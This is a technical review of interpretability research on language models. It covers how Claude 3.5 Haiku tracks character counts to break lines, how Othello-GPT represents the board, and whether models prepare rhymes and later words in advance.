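In two tasks narrower than factual recall, a short program can calculate both the quantity the model must track and the output that should follow. One is deciding where to end a line of text, which Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller language models (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2025). The other is choosing a legal move in the board game Othello, which several groups have studied in a small transformer trained only on lists of moves. When a model recalls a fact, by contrast, researchers don't know in advance what its middle layers should hold.

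### Why a model has to count characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model must predict a newline, the token that ends a line, whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only a list of token numbers, which do not include the length of each token or the line width. It has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline, work out the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the word it is about to write.

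Gurnee and colleagues made test texts by removing the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapping it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The main example limits lines to 50 characters and ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called". This line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with its leading space and full stop, so the model should break the line. A second prompt changes the atomic number to 50, which makes the next word "tin", and this fits because it takes up only 5 characters.

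The prompt doesn't include the line-length limit. Its first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines such clues from several lines.

### A count that lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among them. Individual states are noisier than these averages, and probes for the exact count were typically off by about 5 characters. A linear probe on the hidden state after layer 1 predicted the count almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but that result doesn't establish that the model stores the count along a single direction, with longer lines further along it.

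Sparse features were consistent with this result. Ten features responded to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Usually two were active at once, and their relative strength indicated where the count fell between them.

A curve that bends through six dimensions can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length while leaving room between neighbouring counts. Along a single straight line, the model would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between neighbours. Giving every count its own direction would use up 150 dimensions.

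The other advantage is in comparing the character count *i* with the line width *k*. If both were single numbers, an attention head's score, which is the product of a query and a key, would grow with *i* × *k*. A line with 42 of its 50 characters used would score 2,100, and one with 100 of 150 used would score 15,000, even though the first has 8 characters left and the second has 50. Shifting or rescaling the two numbers first would not produce a score that peaks near the end of a line.

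On a circle, it is easy to produce such a peak. Suppose the model places the count at an angle of 2*i* degrees and the width at 2*k* degrees. The dot product of the two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when *i* = *k*. If a head first rotates the count by 10 degrees, the score becomes

score = cos(2° × (*i* + 5 − *k*)),

which is largest when the line is 5 characters short of its limit. With a limit of 50, the score is 0.64 at 20 characters, 0.99 at 42 and 1 at 45. The same rotation works for a limit of 100, where the score peaks at 95.

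The peak on this circle is broad. The extra dimensions of the real curve sharpen it but also add ripples, so the score falls away from the peak and then rises slightly again further out. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights mostly suppresses these smaller rises.

Multiple attention heads build the curve together. Several heads in the first layer each estimate the character count by allowing about four characters for every token since the previous newline, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

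### From the count to the space left

The model records the line width at newline tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, called boundary heads, that compare a query formed from the count at the current token with a key formed from the width at the previous newline. As in the circle example, these heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset.

In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report that the probe directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream. After the boundary head's query and key matrices rotate these directions, the maximum similarity is close to 1, and it occurs where the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. This rotation is the step in the task that comes closest to pure reformatting, because it changes the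 directions that carry the count but not the count itself. However, the rotated version exists only inside the head, which uses it to set how much it attends to the newline.

The head's output to the residual stream then depends on how strongly it attends to the newline, and therefore on the space left. One head is not enough to determine that space, since its output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other boundary heads use different offsets, and their outputs vary most over different ranges. The sum of the heads' outputs spaces the character counts evenly along a curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variance for the number of remaining characters.

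This step does more than reformat the count, because the head combines two stored numbers, the characters used and the line width, into the number of characters left, which the decision depends on. A line with 42 of 50 characters used and one with 92 of 100 used both have 8 left, so the new quantity no longer distinguishes them.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model still has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, so it needs a candidate for that word before writing it. Gurnee and colleagues took hidden states from about 90% of the way through the network and averaged them for each combination of space left and next-token length. The model represented the two quantities in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so changing one hardly moved the state along the directions used for the other.

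If the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word were both added to the same direction, the state would contain only their sum. Eight characters left and a ten-character word would look the same as ten left and an eight-character word, although the line should break only in the first case. With separate axes, these cases become the points (8, 10) and (10, 8), and a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. The unembedding can subtract one coordinate from the other because subtraction is a weighted sum.

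| Quantity | "aluminum" prompt | "tin" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used | 42 | 42 |
| Line limit | 50 | 50 |
| Characters left | 8 | 8 |
| Characters the next word needs | 10 | 5 |
| Left minus needed | −2 | +3 |
| Correct next token | newline | "tin" |

Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear boundary to the averages and tested it on real text. It gave a true line break a higher score than a non-break 91% of the time (chance is 50%). Some of the errors arise because Haiku predicts a different word from the one that follows. The researchers also say the linear boundary cannot be the whole mechanism, since some words take several tokens to write.

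The attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt shows the same two paths converging. A late feature influences the output most, raising the newline logit and lowering the "aluminum" logit. Its two largest inputs are a feature that promotes "aluminum" and one that detects the approaching end of the line.

### Tests on the line-breaking mechanism

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues set the count's subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and changed little otherwise. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same size. Removing the subspace that represents the space left also mainly affected predictions where the next token was a newline.

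They also gave the model false counts. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average state for the true count and added the average for another count *c*:

*h* patched = *h* original − *μ*(42) + *μ*(*c*).

The researchers made this change at three neighbouring early layers and adjusted the preceding token's count to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Replacing the model's value for the space left on the line with a false one also changed the newline prediction.

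In another test, Gurnee and colleagues changed only the input text. They inserted the string "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark a new starting point for a line, and some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. In the altered prompt, these heads attended to both "@@" and the previous newline, and the insertion disrupted the newline prediction. The researchers call this a visual illusion.

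They then inserted 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot were mostly code delimiters, and the pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to have larger effects. This correlation alone would be modest evidence, because stray code could disturb a prediction in many ways, but it is stronger given that the researchers picked "@@" after studying what the heads do elsewhere.

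A failed probe may mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong quantity, position or shape of representation. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without sparse features and made little progress. They trained probes for a mixture of token position and line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the width to appear only at newline tokens, and they started by looking for a single direction.

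### A transformer that learns a board from moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves gives only the squares played, so to know which moves are legal, a player has to work out the current colour of each disc, which may have changed several times.

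Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which players can place discs. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

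Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 26% of the time, so the extra layer alone could not explain their accuracy. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

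### Why "mine" and "yours" suit the choice of a move

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") instead of as black or white. The accuracy of linear probes for these new labels rose from 90.9% at the first layer tested to 99.6% near the end, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75%.

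Both sets of labels describe the same board, but converting between them requires multiplication. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *p* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is *m* × *p*:

| Colour of the disc | Player to move | Label | *m* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | Yours | −1 | −1 |
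| White | Black | Yours | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 | −1 |

If the hidden state stores *m* and *p* on two axes, a linear probe can read *m*. A disc is black when *m* and *p* have the same sign and white when their signs differ, so no weighted sum of the two separates black from white, as in the earlier example of red and blue. This explains why Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, and why its success misled them about how the model represents the board.

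The "mine" and "yours" format suits choosing a move because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players. A square is legal if it is empty and a line of "yours" discs next to it ends in a "mine" disc. With black and white labels, the model would need two versions of this rule and would have to choose between them based on whose turn it was. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) make the same argument in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* for treating "mine" and "yours" as the more natural labels.

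The labels also change each turn, so an unflipped disc is "mine" at one position in the move list and "yours" at the next. Because stored entries never change, the model computes the board again at each position for the player about to move. Some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which helps produce the relative labels directly.

Nanda and colleagues traced the simplest part of this process through the weights. Once someone plays A4, that square is never empty again. Attention heads in the first layer read the token for A4 at its own position and write to later positions in roughly the opposite direction to "A4 is empty". The cosine similarity between the written direction and the "is empty" direction averaged −0.86 over the 60 squares. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate after them.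 The heads therefore convert a stored move into a fact about the board, in directions that later layers can use.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the board probes with summaries of the game that ignore flipping, including a board on which discs never change owner. It finds that the claim that the model learns the board holds most strongly for the relative labels. It also reports that the model's next move is legal at 99.94% of positions overall but at 98.67% after a pass, when a player with no legal move misses a turn. The list of moves does not mark passes, so a pass makes it harder to tell whose discs are "mine".

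### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by changing one square inside it. They adjusted the hidden state at the latest move until the nonlinear probe reported the new board, repeated this at each of the later layers, and looked at the model's next move. If the new board had *N* legal moves, they took the model's *N* highest-scoring moves and counted every illegal move included and every legal one missed. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the linear direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Their comparison shows the average number of errors per board:

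| Change to one square | Hidden state left alone | Adjusted with the nonlinear probe | Linear direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each wrong choice counts as two errors because an illegal move replaces a legal one, so an average of 0.10 means about one wrong move for every 20 boards. Li and colleagues also changed squares to produce boards that no legal game could reach, so the model could not have memorised their legal moves. On those boards, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

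These results imply that later layers combine the changed square with the others. Changing the owner of the same disc makes different moves legal on different boards, but the added direction is the same each time. If that direction acted only on the unembedding, it could not produce the right set of moves for each board.

Li and colleagues also changed one square at a time to see which squares the model's chosen move depended on. These were almost exactly the squares that made the move legal. In a copy of the model trained on championship games, where players were trying to win, the move also depended on many other squares.

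The changes had to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues switched a disc at one layer and the next layer switched it back, apparently using information the researchers had not changed. Nanda and colleagues also had to intervene at several layers to change the prediction. The experiments show that the model uses its representation of the board, but they do not identify a single layer where the model converts that representation into a move.

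### One board or many local rules

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the conversion in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees fitted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). A typical rule might be that a square is empty, the next one on the diagonal holds an opponent's piece, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. A neuron that follows this rule converts information about three squares into support for the token for that move.

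They found these neurons mainly in layers 5 and 6, while layers 0 to 4 appeared to build the representation of the board. To test individual rules, they set the neurons for one pattern to zero and looked at positions where that pattern made a move legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average, compared with 0.031 in control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal. Outside the central 4 × 4 squares, its probability fell below a hundredth of the original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the control positions. So the neurons contribute to the moves their rules predict, but the model can usually produce a legal move without them.

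Local rules also help to build the model's representation of the board. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron from earlier work that responds when the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the opponent. The rule does not depend on who owned B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other components have to correct it. Not everything in the model follows such rules. Singh and colleagues also cite work on broader circuits that track changes of ownership over many moves, and their trees would miss these circuits.

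The evidence for local rules is compatible with the evidence for a shared board, because many separate rules can write to the same "mine" and "yours" directions and many others can read from them. The probes and interventions show that these shared directions exist and affect the moves, while the neuron studies suggest that the model fills them in piece by piece. The model may also use intermediate steps. Nanda and colleagues found a linear direction for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. When they removed it, the model predicted moves mostly as if the disc had not been flipped. Measured against that unflipped board, its errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486.

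The model may also find legal moves without using the full board. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in the logit lens at an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the full board. This happened more often toward the end of the game, and it still happened when Nanda and colleagues checked only the squares needed to make each move legal. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the model's internal board still changed its moves at this stage, with errors falling from 1.988 to 0.112, so the model seems to use both the board and some other method.

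The results also depend on which games the model was trained on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier findings about the version trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, this version could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. When researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. A probe can recover the board from such a model even though the model's predictions can differ for identical boards. In the version trained on random games, Cao and colleagues could distinguish legal from illegal moves with linear probes, but they left causal tests of the probe directions to future work.

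### How much the two cases establish

Both cases meet much of the standard set out earlier for demonstrating reformatting. In each, researchers found the information in an earlier and a later form, and changing the earlier form changed the output as predicted. In line breaking, they also identified the heads that connect the two forms and showed how the weights make that connection.

These experiments have not yet shown that the effect passes through the proposed step. Gurnee and colleagues changed the count and the space left in separate experiments. A direct test would change the count in the "aluminum" prompt from 42 to 30 while holding the boundary heads' outputs at their original values. The word would now fit, so if the model still broke the line, the count must affect the decision mainly through those heads. In Othello-GPT, the equivalent test would change a square while holding fixed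 the neurons that detect legal patterns. Removing those neurons has only a weak effect, which suggests that some of the influence would bypass them.

In both cases, the model also does more than change the format of stored information, since it computes the space left from two numbers and a legal move from several squares. The strong thesis holds best for smaller steps within these tasks, such as the rotation inside a boundary head or the rewriting of a played move as "not empty".

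Some evidence suggests that the findings extend beyond the original models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned similar representations of the board. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the rows and columns of tables with curves like the one for character counts, and they cite similar curves for colours, dates and years.

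But these tasks were also unusually easy to study. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the line-breaking mechanism is so clear partly because models do the task very well, and they think their geometric approach would be hard to apply to concepts that do not vary along a known scale. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) examines the AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows language models build world models and have some understanding of the world. It accepts that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but limits that conclusion to Othello.

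Even in the line-breaking task, Gurnee and colleagues traced only the numerical steps in detail. They described how Haiku compares the space left on the line with the length of "aluminum", but relied on sparse features alone to explain how it arrived at the word itself.

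## Do models prepare words and actions before they reach them?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can only decide whether "aluminum" fits on a line if it has that word as a candidate before writing it. The model prepares the word only one token ahead, and training already rewards it for predicting the next token. That training doesn't explain a rhyme as easily, because the rhyming word may be eight tokens away when the line begins. If a hidden state already holds the rhyme at that point and affects what the model writes, the model has stored part of its output in advance. Similarly, people in the brain experiments chose a button press well before they could make it.

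### What one hidden state reveals about later tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how many upcoming tokens could be recovered from a single hidden state of GPT-J, one of the models used to study factual recall. For example, a model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers tried to recover "York" as well as "New" from the hidden state at "in".

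The most successful method copied this state into another prompt, made of ten vectors instead of words, and let GPT-J continue from there. The vectors had been trained to make GPT-J reproduce its original continuation. With states from the middle layers, the method recovered the token after next in more than 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for guessing that token from the one just before it. The method's accuracy was 95% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was above 90%, and 26% when that confidence was below 30%.

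These figures overstate what the hidden state contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. When they tried to recover "York", they also gave the model "New" as text, so not all the information had to come from the hidden state. The trained vectors may also have contributed some of the information, as the tuned lens's translator can.

The model needs the location of Madison Square Garden to predict "New", and the same information then helps it predict "York". Even a perfect score would therefore not show that the model had prepared "York".

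### Useful now or useful later

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for such results. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position that is needed only at later positions. The second is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the result happens to be useful at later positions too.

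They tested the two explanations by changing how models learn. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted each token. Let ℓ(*j*) be the loss at position *j*, and let θ(*i*) be the weights as the model uses them at position *i*. The weights are the same at every position, but their effects can be separated:

total gradient = sum of ∂ℓ(*j*)/∂θ(*i*) over all *i* and all *j* ≥ *i*.

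The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current position, while those with *j* > *i* change the computation there to improve later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine removed the *j* > *i* terms and called the resulting method myopic training. A model trained this way can still read earlier positions through attention, but training never adjusts the computation at those positions to help later predictions. If breadcrumbs fully explain the effect, myopic training should barely worsen the model's predictions.

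On an artificial task it cost a great deal. At each position *n*, the model received a random number *x*(*n*) and a marker telling it which of two answers to give. With probability *p*, the answer was

*y*(*n*) = sin(10 *x*(*n* − 1)) + … + sin(10 *x*(*n* − 10)),

and otherwise it was just *x*(*n*). The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer, but any of the next ten positions may need it. A model that computes each sine as the number arrives only has to add them up later. One that waits has to compute ten sines at once.

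With *p* at 0.3, the ordinary two-layer model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. With *p* at 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never needed, but the ordinary model still computed them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number from the ordinary model's hidden state after the first layer, and the sines of earlier numbers only after the second. A linear probe cannot compute these sines from the numbers themselves, so the model must have converted each number into the sine that later answers required and stored it.

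The result was different for ordinary text. Wu, Morris and Levine trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on 64-token passages. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the improvement that comes from reading earlier text.

Another model was trained to predict only the next token, using the ordinary model's stored states. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model loses very little accuracy on the next token by also preparing for later ones.

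Myopic training reduced performance more in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary training before the researchers continued it with either ordinary or myopic training, so the comparison differs somewhat from the one with GPT-2. Both experiments average over all tokens, and rhyming words are rare in most text, so a model could prepare every rhyme in advance and the average would barely change.

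### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme, "habit", were already active at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

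Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku much more likely to write lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". Adding a direction for "green" could make the line end in "green", which does not rhyme. The changes also affected the middle of the line. The phrase "like a", which suits a comparison with a rabbit, disappeared when the line ended in "habit".

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that outsiders cannot reproduce these results because they come from one closed model and an expensive method. Like Hanna and Ameisen, they use the terms "forward planning" and "backward planning" for what the Haiku experiments tested. In forward planning, a hidden state holds information about a later word and causes the model to write it. In backward planning, that information also shapes the words in between so that they lead to the planned word.

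Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if the model's representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That doesn't meet the second requirement, because the word in between, "is", would follow whatever the capital was. Predicting later tokens with a probe isn't enough to show planning either, since a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future tokens without working back from any goal.

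Forward planning means the model uses the stored information. Backward planning also requires the model to convert information about "rabbit" into support for other words, such as "like".

### Writing "an" because "accountant" comes next

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the shortest possible case of backward planning. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so a model has to settle on "accountant" to choose correctly between "a" and "an". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

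The two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy improved steadily with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. In a related task, where the correct answer was that "there is 1" dog left, the smaller models could work out the number but wrote "there are 1 dog", so their difficulty was not arithmetic.

In the attribution graphs, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they increased the activity of features that promote "an". Removing the "accountant" features made the model worse at writing "an", and strengthening them made it much better on examples it had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and probably the model's default.

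The "accountant" features influenced the choice of article mostly through other features, presumably including those that promote "an", rather than by raising the score of "an" directly. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened or removed the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects became much smaller, and strengthening them now hurt as often as it helped.

This evidence meets part of the standard for demonstrating reformatting, since holding the later features fixed removed most of the effect. It would be stronger if the researchers had held only the "an" features fixed, then inserted those features alone to see whether the effect returned. The step works out how the word begins and discards the rest, so it does more than copy the word into a new format.

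### Steering the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyming sounds, they had another model write about a hundred opening lines. To move a couplet from words like "sick" to words like "pain", they computed

*s* = 1.5 × (average *h* for "pain" lines − average *h* for "sick" lines)

and added *s* to the hidden state at a single token. Researchers call this steering.

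Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. With steering, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced a correct rhyme without it. In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model's second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the model was steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

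This result alone is weak evidence for planning. Adding the difference between "pain" and "sick" at the word "sick" may make later layers treat it as a different word, much as if the researchers had edited the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to that change, even if it doesn't select a rhyme until the end of the second line.

Another test was more informative about the words between the line break and the rhyme. The researchers took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to complete what was left. If the earlier words lead toward the rhyme, the model should often supply it without having seen what it must rhyme with. All the models did this more often than chance, and steered lines led to their new rhymes at similar rates. Because the test removes only the last word of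 the second line, it doesn't show whether the preparation began at the line break or just before the end.

Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the newline. The newline has no sound of its own, so an effect from steering there is harder to explain as a change to the rhyming word. This steering had a clear effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models.

### From a rhyming sound to a particular word

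Maar and colleagues traced what happens to the rhyme after the newline in Gemma2 9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, read from the last word of the first line and the newline after it, but they contribute much only at certain positions, usually near the end.

The researchers tested the two heads on four couplets. One began "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and its second line reached "enduring" and could continue with either "every trick" or "sun and rain". Before steering, the logit of "sun" was 2.6 lower than that of "every". Steering at the newline toward words like "pain" put it 5.48 higher. When the researchers left the newline alone and gave only these two heads their steered outputs, it was 4.61 higher, so the heads accounted for

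(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 89%

of the effect. Across the four couplets, the figure ranged from 59% to 93%.

Information about the sound sits at the end of the first line, two heads copy it forward, and feed-forward layers 30 to 39 turn it into support for particular words, such as "sun", that make "rain" possible. Patching these layers reproduced almost all of the steering effect. No other rhyme study comes as close to tracing a conversion. But the evidence comes from four couplets, at positions the researchers chose because steering had a large effect there. They also did not test whether holding these layers' outputs fixed removes the effect.

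In all 23 of the same models, steering at the question mark could change the answer to a question from "an eye" to "a heart", including the article. The heads that carried the rhyme contributed little to these answers, and a head in layer 39 seemed to matter more. A model may therefore have several separate ways of preparing a word.

### Rhymes that a model stores but does not use

Ma and Rui compared probing with patching across 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained probes to predict the last word of a couplet's second line from the hidden state at the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. These probes did far better than probes looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, which did no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

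Ma and Rui compared probes at the newline with probes at the first token of the second line, to control for what a probe could learn anywhere in the couplet. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the newline probes did clearly better only in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, they did clearly better at every size, and their advantage rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

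They then patched between pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and counted how often the second line took the other prompt's rhyme. When they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position, the largest models and one smaller Gemma model gave these results:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
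|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B depended on the rhyme information at the newline. The other models also had this information there, but seemed to go back to the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may pick up information about the previous word's sound by attending to that word, even if no later position reads it from the newline.

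In early layers of Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word at a single layer redirected the rhyme, but patching the newline did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, and the redirection rate at the newline reached 63% at layer 33. This estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 transferred most of the rhyme information to the newline. At the newline, three of them placed at least 95% of their attention on the rhyming word. When Ma and Rui passed the changed rhyme through only these five heads, the second line used the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of patching the whole state. Using five randomly chosen heads instead had no effect, and neither did patching feed-forward layers at the newline.

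Attention therefore moved information about the rhyme from one position to another. We don't know whether it also changed the information's format, because patching a whole hidden state gives the same result either way. Patching subspaces at the rhyming word and at the newline could show whether the five heads write the sound along the same directions they read it from.

### Looking back near the end of the line

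Hanna and Ameisen found a different process in Qwen-3. In their attribution graphs, the model started the second line with little sign of a planned rhyme. Partway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry became active. These led the model to attend back to the end of the first line, where it picked up features for the rhyming sound. The rhyme features stayed active until the model wrote a rhyme.

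To test this, they weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with a word in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is fairly close to their normal rate, since even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without this intervention. The result shows forward planning in the sense that the stored sound affected a later word.

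The evidence for backward planning was weaker. The intermediate words also changed, so Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changes made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from the original line and the altered one, then asked the model to finish each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. The model was equally likely to produce that rhyme in either case.

They did find some preparation over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model activated a feature for a specific word just before writing a phrase that contained it. For example, a feature for "night" was active just before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features at the openings of children's stories, models sometimes wrote whole phrases that led to the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but the effect was sensitive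 to how strongly the features were added.

### Planning in poems and in code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The researchers concluded that the model had improvised, combining features for sounds with features for compulsion that fitted "had to grab".

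Their definition of planning has two parts. First, a feature must directly promote a word that the model will write later, and that word must be among the top tokens when they apply the unembedding to the feature's direction. Second, suppressing the feature earlier in the text must remove the planned word from the output, and must also change the next token and at least one other word leading up to the planned word.

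The researchers applied this test to 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not clearly classify the other 36. In one planned case, the task was to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active while the model was predicting a comma, eight tokens before the "1". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the instruction to sort by the second element.

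A more doubtful case involves a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the totals of balls stacked in a triangular pyramid. The earliest feature for the "2" in the formula was at the word "find" in the instructions. That word seems to come before the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers, so the hidden state there could not yet contain a plan for the formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but may have done so by disturbing how the model processed the task.

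Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They take this as a sign that instruction training improves a planning ability the base model already has, although 13 problems are too few to establish that.

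### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies differ in what they changed and in what they counted as success:

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the rhyme change? | Did the earlier words lead to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the newline | Yes | Yes, in the examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | Average states at the last word or newline | In all at the last word, mainly in two at the newline | Yes, more often than chance |
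| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for later words | Only at the last step | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Sound features at the end of the first line | Often, in larger models | Little evidence |
| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | Whole states at the last word or newline | In most at the last word, only in Gemma-3-27B at the newline | Not tested |

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models, since Ma and Rui got different results from the same test on different models. Size alone cannot explain this, because changes at the newline affected the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but hardly at all in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

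How the models divide text into tokens doesn't explain it either. Gemma models treat the comma and the newline at the end of a line as separate tokens, while Qwen and Llama models combine them. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them, and patching their newlines had no effect.

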